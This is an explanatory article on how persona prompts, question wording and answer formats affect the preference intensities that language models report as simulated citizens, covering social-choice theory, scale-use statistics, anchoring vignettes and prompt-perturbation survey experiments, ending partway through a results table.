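# How wording, response format and persona prompts change the strength of preference that language models report

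## What preference intensity means for a simulated citizen, and why it is measured

A simulated citizen is a language model that answers questions as a described person who stands for part of a population. A persona prompt tells the model whom to answer as, such as a married 58-year-old electrician in Ohio with a household income of $74,000. Researchers turn the answers of many simulated citizens into numbers, which they use to estimate what a public would want or to train other models. Often the numbers record only which of two outcomes each citizen prefers. Sometimes researchers also want to know the citizen's preference intensity, which is a number for how strongly the citizen prefers that outcome.

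### A simulated citizen assembly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated a citizen assembly in order to change a language model's political preferences. Real citizen assemblies choose their members by lot so that they resemble the country's population, and the simulation does the same. The team began with 373 short descriptions of possible outcomes and paired them into 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes is preferable. Outcomes in the study range from a national carbon tax to the gift of a kayak.

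For each question, they drew six profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly household survey. Each profile gave age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. They randomly made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal chance, and the persona prompt included a line on how to play each party. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, then cast one vote as each of the six citizens.

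The share of votes for outcome A was the training target for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If four of the six citizens chose A, training moved the model's probability of answering "A" towards 4/6. Training minimised −*p* log *P*(A) − (1 − *p*) log *P*(B), where *p* is the share of votes for A and *P* is the model's probability of each answer. A further term penalised changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary text, to protect its general abilities.

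The team trained on 10,196 of the questions and kept 2,550 for testing. On the test questions, the small model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% after. Its policy preferences also moved, visibly reducing what the team regarded as political bias. A modest drawback was that, in open-ended questions, the model named the outcome it valued most 30.0% of the time after training, down from 36.6%.

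None of this requires measuring how much a citizen cares. Each simulated citizen's vote moves the target by one sixth, whether they would march in the street over the carbon tax or have only a slight preference. The vote share therefore measures how widespread a preference is, not how strong it is. Five citizens who barely lean towards A produce the same 5/6 as five who care intensely. Mazeika and colleagues describe the shares as capturing nuances in the assembly's utilities (its numerical values for outcomes), but a rise from 4/6 to 5/6 shows only that one more citizen chose A.

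*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains the reason more generally. If one person chooses between the same options many times, and chooses less consistently when the options are close in value, then the frequencies of the choices reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant. It is no longer obvious that the frequencies reveal utilities when each choice comes from a different person, as in the assembly, which pools single votes from different citizens.

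### Why anyone would want the strength as well

People have long complained that votes don't record how strongly voters care. Kendall and Carey (1968) illustrate this in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* with two couples deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or just sit and chat. Three of them have a preference but don't much care. Mr. Smith is tired, can't face bridge, and cares a good deal. Suppose the other three all lean towards bridge. Bridge would win a vote by three to one, but most hosts would not choose it.

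The same thing can happen in an assembly of six. If four citizens prefer outcome A by one point each and two prefer outcome B by five points each, A wins the vote 4 to 2, but B wins on total points, 10 to 4.

Voting theorists use distortion to measure how much a voting rule can lose by ignoring how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best option's average utility to that of the chosen option, so a perfect rule scores 1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* cites the classic result that, with *m* options, the distortion of any rule that receives only rankings grows at least as fast as √*m*, even if the rule may use lotteries, because a ranking looks the same whether a voter has a strong preference or has broken a tie. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) defines a "price of ignoring intensities" as the largest ratio, over all elections,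 between the best distortion achievable without knowing intensities and the best achievable when they are known. Both measures describe worst cases, and ignoring intensity may lose far less on an ordinary policy question.

Similar concerns arise in training AI models, where human labellers usually say only which of two responses is better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for also collecting the strength of each preference. In its experiments, labellers ranked responses and then stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one.

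Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study a system that consults simulated people while answering a user's contentious question. The system might hold a thousand simulations and consult only ten, so it has to choose ten whose answers represent everybody. The theory represents each person's preferences as a reward, a number for every possible response. The selection procedure starts with a high reward threshold and gradually lowers it for everyone at once. A person approves a response as soon as their reward for it reaches the threshold, so someone whose rewards were all high would start approving before anyone else. The guarantee of representation is therefore meaningful only if a reward of 0.8 means the same thing for two different people, which the theory so far assumes. Kraiczy and colleagues had no human rewards for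 their experiments and predicted each simulation's viewpoint instead.

Not everyone agrees that intensity should count, since one person, one vote is a principle as well as a convenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* says that using only rankings may be reasonable in elections, because we often cannot get more than a ranking out of voters, while a planner who compares the welfare effects of policies may have good reason to use more. This practical reason for using only rankings is weaker for simulated citizens, because they can be asked anything, any number of times, and nearly always give a number. It is less clear whether that number measures anything. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) argues against letting simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions. That advice doesn't settle how to interpret intensities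 in research, or in a training target like the assembly's.

### Direction, intensity and comparison between people

*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) defines preference intensity for human survey respondents. It represents a person's view of a policy that would change the status quo as a number *u* between −1 and 1. The sign of *u* is the direction of the preference, positive if the person prefers the reform and negative if they prefer the status quo. The absolute value |*u*| is the intensity. Two people at 0.2 and 0.9 both prefer the reform, but the second cares more about it.

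Saying that an electrician prefers a carbon tax gives the direction of the preference. Adding that the electrician prefers it by three points on a six-point scale gives the intensity. Neither statement establishes the interpersonal comparison that the electrician wants the tax more than a teacher wants to avoid it. Even if the electrician's three points and the teacher's two are each accurate on that citizen's own scale, we don't know whether a point represents the same strength of preference for both.

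Adding up intensities assumes that a gain of one point is equally large for every citizen. In the assembly of six, B won by 10 points to 4 because two citizens reported fives. If those two simply prefer large numbers, and their five means what everyone else's one means, B's total should be 2 and A wins with 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a statement about the ratio of two people's gains a unit comparison. Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, treated such comparisons between people as meaningless. If they do have meaning, the impossibility goes away, and adding up utilities becomes one of the available rules.

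In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) examine what could make one person's point of utility equal to another's. They begin with Luce and Raiffa's 1957 remark that we seem to have no "outside thing" that both people could measure, and they propose a way to supply one. Suppose one more unit of some good adds exactly one to any person's utility, whatever else that person has. A utility difference of three is then equivalent to three more units of the good for everybody. They prove that a planner who relies on such a common unit, and otherwise keeps to Arrow's conditions, must add the utilities up. Their result concerns when a planner may justifiably treat utility differences as lying on one scale. They do not claim that people with equal numbers feel equally well off.

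Simulated citizens may use a rating scale differently from one another, even when a single model writes all the answers, because a persona prompt can change a citizen's manner of answering along with the opinions. In their assembly, Mazeika and colleagues prompt the model to fit each citizen's accent, tone and choice of words to the profile. A model that plays one citizen as blunt and another as polite could well give the blunt one bigger numbers on every question, and the blunt citizen would then appear to care more about everything.

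Researchers can check how strongly people say they care about an issue against what they do. In Cavaillé and colleagues' account, the more people care, the more likely they are to give up time or money for the issue, so the survey let respondents donate to a cause or write to a senator. A simulated citizen has no money to donate and no senator to represent it, and although it can generate a letter, it gives up nothing by doing so. Researchers can still compare its answers with those of the people it describes, or test whether its reported intensities stay similar when they ask in another way.

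### Three ways of getting a number

An elicitation is the whole procedure for getting a preference from the model: the persona prompt, the question, the options, the answer format and the scoring. Most elicitations of intensity ask for a rating, a series of forced choices, or a sum of money. The three sample prompts below ask the Ohio electrician about the same issue.

A rating is the simplest:

> You are the person described above. On a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly in favour), how do you feel about each of these outcomes? (i) The country introduces a carbon tax. (ii) The country keeps its present taxes.

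Intensity can be measured as the gap between two ratings, but surveys of people often ask for it directly. In Cavaillé and colleagues' version, respondents say whether they favour or oppose a policy, then whether they do so "a great deal, moderately, or a little", which gives a score from −3 to +3. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) prompts a model to score from 1 to 6 how far a described user would agree with a statement, and treats the score as that user's utility. A 6 on this scale means that the statement completely captures the user's opinion and reasoning, so someone with a mild opinion would also get a 6 if the statement summarised it perfectly. Even with better labels, a rating depends on words like "strongly", and Cavaillé and colleagues warn that people do not all mean the same thing by "extremely important".

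A forced choice does away with the scale:

> You are the person described above. Which would you prefer? Option A: the country introduces a carbon tax. Option B: the country keeps its present taxes. Reply with "A" or "B" only.

A single answer shows which option a model prefers but not how strongly, so researchers repeat the question and count the answers. Mazeika and colleagues typically ask each question ten times, with the model set to vary its answers, and swap the order of the options. They then fit a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which each outcome's utility is a random draw around an average and the outcome with the higher draw is chosen. Ten choices out of ten imply a wide gap between the average utilities, and six out of ten imply a narrow one. They used this method on language models answering as themselves and on simulated politicians, created by putting a line such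 as "You are Joe Biden" before the question. They did not use it on the assembly's citizens, who only voted. The method works only if weak preferences produce inconsistent answers. A citizen who mildly but reliably favours the tax will choose it ten times out of ten, and the model will overestimate the strength of that preference.

Money offers a unit from outside the questionnaire:

> You are the person described above. Think about whether you prefer a national carbon tax or taxes as they are now. What is the most you would pay per year, in dollars, to get the outcome you prefer instead of the other? Reply with one number.

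Prompts like this are more common for goods than for policies. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) give a model a user's stated preferences and ask for the highest price that user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They treat the answer as the utility of having the item over not buying it. They also present pairs of offers and ask how much the price of the second would have to change for the user to have no preference between them. A positive amount means the second offer is better, so this one number gives both the direction and the intensity of the preference. *LLM-SAA* (2026) adds a persona: the model plays a described person who has a chocolate worth 44 Philippine pesos, and states how much extra, from 0 to 100 pesos, that person would pay to swap it for each of several others.

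Dollars may not work as the "outside thing", because a dollar may not matter equally to households with different incomes, and the assembly's profiles include household income. A rich citizen who cares a little can offer more money than a poor one who cares a lot. Caradonna and Raines give an example in which adding up money measures of welfare ranks two tax reforms in the opposite order from adding up properly comparable utilities.

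Suppose that the electrician and a retired teacher in Oregon both favour the carbon tax, and that a rating prompt gives the electrician a gap of four points and the teacher a gap of two. A researcher then repeats the question in dollars, as a series of forced choices, with the options reversed, or with the same profile in different words. Both citizens might favour the tax every time, and a study that checked only direction would report perfect stability. Anyone who plans to add intensities up, or to give more weight to those who care more, also needs to know whether the electrician's preference remains stronger than the teacher's in each version.

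## How a change of format can alter measured intensity without altering the preference

Suppose a researcher rewords the carbon tax question, and the electrician's gap falls from four points to two while the teacher's stays at two. The electrician, as the model plays the part, may want the tax less under the new wording. Or the preference may be the same, and the persona may report it with smaller numbers. A short equation distinguishes these possibilities and shows which changes matter when someone adds up the numbers.

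### Shifts and stretches

Let *f* stand for one complete way of asking: a wording, an order of options and a response format. Call it a format for short. The value that persona *i* reports for option *x* under format *f* is

> reported value = *a*(*i*, *f*) + *b*(*i*, *f*) × *u*(*i*, *x*) + error

Here *u*(*i*, *x*) is how much the persona values the option, regardless of format. The shift *a* is a constant added to all of the persona's answers, and the stretch *b* is a positive number that multiplies all of its gaps. The error varies from one answer to the next. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, use nearly the same equation for people who rate their own happiness. They give each person one typical shift and stretch, but a simulated citizen may need a new pair for every format.

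To see what each part does, imagine that the electrician rates the carbon tax 5 and present taxes 2, and that the teacher now opposes the tax, rating it 2 and present taxes 4. The tax wins by 7 points to 6. If a new format makes the teacher rate everything one point higher, the totals become 8 and 7, and the tax still leads by one. In general, the difference between the totals for options *x* and *z* is

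> sum over all citizens of *b*(*i*, *f*) × [*u*(*i*, *x*) − *u*(*i*, *z*)], plus error

The shifts cancel because each citizen's shift enters both totals, but this requires every citizen to rate both options under the same format. If the generous teacher skips one of the two questions, the extra point stays in the other total. A shift also matters when a researcher infers both direction and intensity from a single answer, such as a score from −3 to +3. A citizen who adds one point to everything would then seem to favour policies that they slightly oppose.

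A stretch that all citizens share does not change the collective ranking. If the new format doubles everyone's gaps, the electrician's three points for the tax become six and the teacher's two against it become four, so the tax still wins, by two points instead of one. But if the format doubles only the teacher's gap, the tax has three points for it and four against, and present taxes win. The teacher's preference in effect counts twice, though nobody decided that it should. Benjamin and colleagues find the same thing in survey averages, where people with larger stretches in effect get larger weights.

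The equation assumes that a format can move and stretch a scale but not bend it. A six-point scale does bend at the top, because someone who has already given a 6 can't show that they like the next option more. In experiments with human respondents, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found only mild departures from a straight-line use of the scale. It then recomputed more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers in leading economics journals, allowing for departures of that size. The signs of the effects were remarkably robust, but their relative sizes were unreliable. This is discouraging for anyone measuring intensity, because they need the relative sizes.

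A more basic assumption is that the persona has some *u* that stays fixed when the format changes. This seems less safe for a language model, which may produce a new valuation for each prompt, than for a person with settled views. Researchers can test it by comparing ratios, because if a format only shifts and stretches the reported numbers, the ratio between two of a persona's gaps stays the same. An electrician who cares twice as much about the carbon tax as about the minimum wage under one wording should care twice as much under another, even if both numbers have halved. When the ratio changes by more than error and bending can explain, the format has changed the preferences themselves.

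The usual check for stability doesn't detect a change that stretches all the gaps between utilities by the same factor. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their fitted utilities depended on superficial features of the prompt by aligning the average utilities from different versions and computing Pearson correlations between them. A high correlation is good evidence that a model orders and spaces the outcomes similarly in both versions, but it would be equally high if one version doubled every gap. For example, utilities of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with utilities of 2, 4 and 6. This hardly matters for one model answering as itself, but it matters a great deal when a model answers as different citizens and one citizen's gaps double while another's don't.

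### Why repeated choices can't separate strong preferences from steady answers

Forced choices give a respondent no scale to stretch, but the Thurstonian model reintroduces a stretch when it converts the choices into numbers.

In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the model's random draws of utility come from normal distributions, with mean μx and variance σx² for outcome *x*, and likewise for *y*. If the draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability of choosing *x* is the probability that this difference is positive:

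> P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. A researcher who sees a citizen choose *x* 84% of the time inverts Φ to get a fitted gap of 1.

The researcher can measure only the gap between the means divided by the noise, which is the square root in the formula. If a citizen's real gap is 1 and the noise is 2, the ratio is 0.5 and the citizen chooses *x* 69% of the time. If the noise falls to 0.49, the ratio rises to about 2.05 and the citizen chooses *x* 98% of the time, though the real gap is still 1. The citizen would also choose *x* 98% of the time if the noise stayed at 2 and the gap grew to 4.1. Asking more questions won't distinguish these two explanations, because both predict the same answers. This is true even with hundreds of outcomes, since multiplying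 all of a citizen's means and standard deviations by ten leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

Economists who study consumer choice call this the problem of scale versus taste. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* that the same data can be described as a consumer choosing with less noise or as a consumer putting proportionally more weight on every feature. They fitted several models to ten sets of hypothetical choices, on subjects from pap smears to pizza delivery. In all ten cases, the best model by two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters let some people have all their weights scaled up or down together. Such scaling seemed to account for more of the variation in choices about medical tests and mobile phones than in choices about pizza and holidays. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that people answer less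 consistently when the options are complicated.

*Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* gives the idea less support. It reports that a model in which people differ only in scale fits worse than one in which their tastes differ, though a model with both does well. The disagreement is about how much of the variation between people comes from all of a person's weights being larger or smaller together. Resolving it would not show whether people with larger weights care more or make fewer errors.

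A researcher can produce this effect in a language model on purpose by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the model's answers. If a model chooses A 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds and lowers the share to 75%. A fitted gap would shrink accordingly, even though the persona, the question and the options are unchanged. A single temperature setting applies to all personas, but a rewording could make one persona's answers steadier without affecting another's.

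Comparisons within one citizen are more reliable. If the noise is the same for all the outcomes, it cancels when we divide one gap by another, so we can infer from choices that the electrician cares twice as much about the tax as about the minimum wage. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) compares hotel-booking models by such ratios. We can't use these ratios to determine whether the electrician cares more than the teacher.

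The problem is worse when a citizen always gives the same answer, because no finite gap fits best. Suppose the electrician chooses the tax ten times out of ten. A fitted gap of 2 gives that record a probability of about 79%, a gap of 3 gives it 99%, and a gap of 4 gives it 99.97%. A larger gap always fits better. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes the same failure in the Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related but uses a slightly different curve. When one item wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting score is infinite. Fiebig and colleagues report a similar problem in one version of their model, where the estimates often "blow up". They attribute this to people who always, or almost always, chose the same option.

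Other comparisons can sometimes keep the gap finite. If the electrician sometimes prefers a kayak to the carbon tax, and sometimes prefers present taxes to the kayak, the kayak links the two policies and the gap between them is finite. Otherwise the researcher has to add something to the data, and a common method is to add half an answer to each side. Ten out of ten then counts as 10.5 out of 11, which makes the gap 1.69. A hundred out of a hundred counts as 100.5 out of 101, which makes it 2.58. The electrician is equally unanimous in both cases, and the second gap is larger only because the question was asked more often.

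### Ana and Ben

An example with two citizens shows how this can change a collective decision. Suppose Ana prefers policy A and Ben prefers policy B. A researcher asks each of them a hundred times which policy they prefer, converts the shares of their answers into preference gaps, and adds up the gaps. The researcher then repeats this with a reworded question.

| | First wording | Fitted gap | Second wording | Fitted gap |
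|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | chooses A 84% of the time | 0.99 for A | chooses A 84% of the time | 0.99 for A |
| Ben | chooses B 69% of the time | 0.50 for B | chooses B 98% of the time | 2.05 for B |
| Together | | A leads by about 0.5 | | B leads by about 1.06 |

Neither person has changed sides, but the pair collectively prefer A under the first wording and B, by twice the margin, under the second. The new wording may have made Ben more aware of what policy B would do for him. Or the old wording may have been a little confusing, and Ben now makes fewer mistakes when choosing. The choices are consistent with both explanations, but the second explanation involves no change in his preference.

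Chance is an unlikely explanation. With a hundred answers from each citizen, the standard error is about 0.2 for the first lead and 0.3 for the second. But the fitted gaps become much less precise as a citizen becomes more decisive, and the most decisive citizens have the most influence on the total. One more answer for B would raise Ben's gap from 0.50 to 0.52 under the first wording, and from 2.05 to 2.33 under the second.

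Counting votes instead of measuring intensities removes the problem only if the researcher counts each citizen's usual answer. In that case, Ana and Ben tie at one vote each under both wordings. Mazeika and colleagues' simulated assembly took a single vote from each citizen on each question. If the model samples such votes at random, an assembly of half Anas and half Bens would give A an average of 57.5% of the votes under the first wording and 43% under the second. The vote share then partly depends on how decisively each citizen answers, even though it was not meant to measure intensity.

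### A test of whether differences between citizens survive

Whether any of this happens in practice is an empirical question, and the experiment that would answer it is simple to describe. Put every persona through every format, several times over, and record the strength of preference each time. Then split each measurement into parts:

> measured gap = overall average + persona effect + format effect + persona-by-format interaction + noise

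The persona effect is the difference between a persona's average across all formats and the overall average. The format effect is the same difference for a format, averaged across all personas. The persona-by-format interaction is the part of the average for a given persona and format that these two effects don't predict. Noise is the variation that remains when the model answers again with the same persona and format. Separating noise from interaction requires these repeated answers.

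Suppose two personas have gaps of (2.0, 2.2, 1.8) and (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) under three wordings. The gaps average 2 for the first persona and 1 for the second. The second wording adds 0.2 to both averages, and the third subtracts 0.2 from both. Persona explains about 90% of the variation and wording explains the rest, with no interaction between them. The first persona's preference is therefore one point stronger under every wording.

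Now suppose the gaps across the three wordings are (2.0, 1.0, 1.5) for the first persona and (1.0, 2.0, 1.5) for the second. Both personas average 1.5, and so do all three wordings, so all of the variation is interaction. A researcher who used only the first wording would report that the first persona cares twice as much as the second. Using only the second wording would give the opposite result, and using only the third would show no difference. Every gap is still positive, so checking only the direction of the preference would miss these differences.

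Statisticians have a theory for designs like this, generalizability theory, and *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) has already applied it to language models, in an audit of the brands they recommend. The full design there separates the variation due to prompts, repeated runs and models, although the figures it reports come from a simpler version. The same approach, fitted to personas and formats, gives a coefficient for how well an experiment can tell personas apart:

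> *G* = *V*(persona) / [*V*(persona) + *V*(interaction)/*F* + *V*(noise)/(*F* × *R*)]

*V* is the variance from each source, *F* is the number of formats and *R* is the number of repeats in each format. If *G* is near 1, another set of formats would show much the same differences between personas.

If the three variances in the formula are equal, measuring each persona a hundred times in one format gives a *G* of about 0.50, while measuring it ten times in each of ten formats gives 0.90. Repeats average away the noise but not the interaction, so a very precise estimate from a single wording can still mostly reflect that wording. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) notes that simulated personas do vary systematically between equivalent wordings, and proposes a significance test that allows for this.

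The format effect doesn't appear in *G* because it shifts all the personas by the same amount, leaving the differences between them unchanged. It can still matter for other purposes. For example, a change of wording could add 0.2 to policy A's lead for every citizen in the sample.

If a change of wording multiplies every persona's gap by the same factor, this harmless stretch looks like an interaction between wording and persona in the raw numbers. For example, if one wording gives two personas gaps of 2 and 1 and another gives them gaps of 4 and 2, the difference between the personas grows from one point to two. Taking logarithms removes the apparent interaction, because doubling a gap always adds the same amount to its logarithm. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the researcher has to set aside any persona whose preference changes direction and report those cases separately.

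The other complication has no such fix. Suppose the model plays one citizen as blunt in every format, and that citizen always reports gaps twice as large as the preference warrants. The difference will survive every rewording, so the test will count it as a persona effect. The variance test can show that a difference in intensity is an artefact of the format, but a difference that passes the test doesn't prove that one citizen really cares more than another.

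### What standardising removes

An obvious remedy for stretches is to put all the citizens' answers on the same scale before adding them up. For each citizen and format, the researcher can subtract the average of the answers from each answer and divide by their standard deviation. Alternatively, the researcher can rescale the answers so that the citizen's least preferred outcome is 0 and the most preferred is 1. Both methods remove any shift or stretch.

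Rescaling everyone's values to the same range also removes any real difference in overall intensity. Say the electrician values three outcomes at 0, 3 and 6, and the teacher values them at 0, 1 and 2. After rescaling, both have 0, 0.5 and 1. This is a good correction if the teacher merely uses smaller numbers, but if the teacher cares a third as much about all three outcomes, it triples the teacher's influence relative to the electrician's. Benjamin and colleagues object to standardising people's survey answers for this reason: it confounds differences in how people use the scale with true differences in what they are reporting. Rescaling preserves only how each citizen divides their concern among the issues, and with only two options it removes that too. Ana's gap and Ben's gap become equal under both wordings, so the result is the same as one person, one vote.

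The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the electrician and the teacher each have a ten-point range and a five-point gap on the carbon tax, on opposite sides, so each gap is 0.5 after rescaling. The list used by Mazeika and colleagues includes an asteroid causing global devastation. If the electrician puts the asteroid 90 points below everything else, the electrician's range becomes 100 and the rescaled tax gap shrinks to 0.05. If the teacher puts it only 10 points below, the teacher's rescaled gap shrinks to 0.25. Adding the asteroid, which was not part of the decision, therefore gives the teacher five times the electrician's weight on the carbon tax.

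Caradonna and Raines treat rescaling of this kind as a choice of unit. In their theory, giving everyone's utilities the same range and then adding them is one legitimate way to make people comparable. Other legitimate ways will generally rank the outcomes differently, so choosing between them requires a further economic or moral argument. A researcher who standardises therefore takes a position on how much each person's preferences count.

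Gerasimou (2026), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, avoids numerical gaps and asks only which of a person's own improvements feels larger. In his example, one football fan values tickets to three matches at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and another values the same tickets at $100, $40 and $20. Both like the first match best. Maximising total dollar value would give the first fan that ticket, since moving up from the second match is worth $500 to that fan and only $60 to the other. But this step is the smaller of the first fan's two steps and the larger of the second fan's, so Gerasimou's rule gives the ticket to the second fan. Stretching one fan's scale, for example by multiplying all the values by ten, would not change the result. For the same reason, the rule can't take into account that one person cares more about everything than another does.

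### What survey researchers can correct in people

To correct for a stretched scale without removing real differences, a researcher needs a question to which everyone has the same true answer. If two people answer it differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, whose country had just voted its long-ruling party out of office. The respondents then rated how much say five imaginary people had. All five lacked clean drinking water. One was about to help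 elect a candidate who had promised to fix the problem, while another, Moses, couldn't vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. When King and colleagues adjusted each person's answer for how that person had rated the vignettes, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

A simplified version of the method shows how it removes both *a* and *b*. Let *y* be a person's rating of themselves, and let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be their ratings of a low and a high vignette. If we define the true levels of the vignettes as 0 and 1, the person's own level is

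> *u* = (*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁)

The subtraction removes the shift, and the division removes the stretch. For simulated citizens, one vignette could describe someone who mildly favours the carbon tax, and another someone who gives up weekends to campaign for it. Suppose the electrician rates their own support at 5, the mild supporter at 3 and the campaigner at 6. The electrician's corrected level is (5 − 3) / (6 − 3), or 0.67. A teacher who rates the same three at 4, 1 and 4 has a corrected level of (4 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 1. The teacher therefore feels as strongly as the campaigner, and more strongly than the electrician, despite reporting a lower number.

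The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the characters in the vignettes, and that everyone understands each vignette in the same way. These assumptions often fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both on older people in eight countries in Africa and Asia, and found that neither held between countries, although people within some of the countries understood the vignettes alike. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, also say that violations are common, and tried replacing some of the text with pictures. Both assumptions could easily fail for simulated citizens too. A model might exaggerate a persona's own feelings while rating other people neutrally. Personas might also understand the same vignette differently, for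 example if a simulated Republican sees the weekend campaigner as a crank and a simulated Democrat sees a committed neighbour.

Benjamin and colleagues reduce the room for interpretation by adding questions unrelated to well-being, such as how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave nine visual questions and nine vignettes to 3,358 online workers. People's ratings of the circles and shapes were weakly correlated with their ratings of their own lives (0.12). The correlation was 0.39 for the vignettes, but that could be partly because people imagine the characters as being like themselves. About 95% of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6, so a person near the top of that range has four times the weight of a person near the bottom. Nearly 90% of the variance in stretch persisted when people answered again about seven weeks later.

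The correction seems to work up to a point, since people's ratings of their own height on a 0–100 scale matched their actual height more closely after it. But habits that carry over from one subject to another account for only about three fifths of the differences in scale use, and questions about grey circles can't measure the rest. Benjamin and colleagues also can't correct one person at a time. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretch was 0.27, while the standard deviation of the estimates across people was only 0.38. Dividing by such an imprecise estimate, which is sometimes close to zero, produces extreme results, so they correct averages and other summaries for the whole sample.

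Because simulated citizens don't get tired, a researcher could ask each of them a thousand calibration questions. That would reduce the error in the estimated stretches, but not any bias from misreading the vignettes. Simulated citizens may also be harder to correct for than people. The characteristics that Benjamin and colleagues measured, such as age, income and education, explain only 14% of the variance in people's stretches. Most of the variation is between people who share these characteristics, so much of it averages out when researchers compare groups. But a simulated citizen is often defined by little more than such characteristics. If a model gives larger numbers when it plays an electrician than when it plays a teacher, it may do so for every electrician in the sample, and averaging over a thousand of them would not remove the stretch.

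## Survey experiments that change the wording, the order and the labels

Testing whether differences between personas persist when the format changes requires many personas, many formats and repeated answers. Several large experiments repeat opinion-survey questions in many formats, but nearly all of them use a model without a persona prompt. They show how much a model's answers change with the format and give only hints about whether some personas' answers would change more than others'.

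### One question in many versions

A typical experiment starts with a survey question, such as how important family is in the respondent's life, and four answer options from "very important" to "not important at all". The researcher then makes perturbations, which are changes that should not affect the preference, such as reversing the list of options or replacing words with synonyms. The model answers each version many times because it samples its words at random and its answer may vary. Each version gets a distribution of answers, such as "very important" 20 times and "rather important" five times.

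A common way to compare two such distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution would serve as a forecast of the other:

> KL divergence = sum over options of *P*(option) × log [*P*(option) / *Q*(option)]

*P* is an option's share of the answers under one version, and *Q* is its share under the other. The result is zero when the shares are identical. If the shares are 80% and 20% under the first version and 50% each under the second, the result is about 0.19.

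KL divergence treats the options as unrelated categories. If a model moves all its answers from "very important" to "rather important", the divergence is infinite, because the second distribution gives the original answer zero probability. It is also infinite if all the answers move to "not important at all". Measuring intensity requires distinguishing these two shifts, which are one step and three steps long. The earth mover's distance, which studies of perturbations seldom use, does this by multiplying the share of answers that move by the number of steps, which gives 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

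### Early results: option letters and human-like biases

Two studies from 2024 shaped later work. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave dozens of models questions from the American Community Survey. Much of the difference between models came from a tendency to pick particular letters and positions, such as option "A". When the researchers randomised the order of the options, the answers moved towards an even spread, whatever the size of the model. Preference strength computed from such answers would mostly reflect the position of the options.

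*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, by Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, tested whether changes to a survey question shift models' answers in the way they shift people's. The study used 2,578 pairs of questions built from a Pew Research Center panel survey, and collected 50 answers to each version from nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Some pairs contained a change that shifts people's answers in a known direction, such as beginning a question with "Wouldn't you agree", which makes people agree more often. Other pairs contained typing errors or scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers. No model matched the human pattern on all five biases tested, and every model's answers shifted significantly under some of the changes that don't affect people. Llama 2's chat versions, which Meta had trained further on human feedback, reacted less than the base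 versions to the changes that sway people, and more to the typing errors.

Those models are now very old, and later experiments find much steadier answers in larger models. The claim that answers are close to random therefore no longer holds in general, although position still affects the answers.

### Sixty-two questions, asked 167,400 times

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro, 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They changed the questions in ten ways: three kinds of typing error, synonyms, a paraphrase, reversed options, a missing "don't know" option, an added or removed midpoint, a sentence telling the model that the question is "very important to my research", and a paraphrase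 combined with reversed options. Each model answered each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews.

The main result is the share of questions on which the distribution of answers did not change (a KL divergence of exactly zero). Here are the shares for five of the perturbations. The figures for reversed options are approximate because they combine results for scales of different lengths.

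| Model | Letters swapped | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Options reversed | Paraphrase and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 58% | 66% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 73% | 60% | 55% | 69% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 71% | 53% | 68% | 45% |
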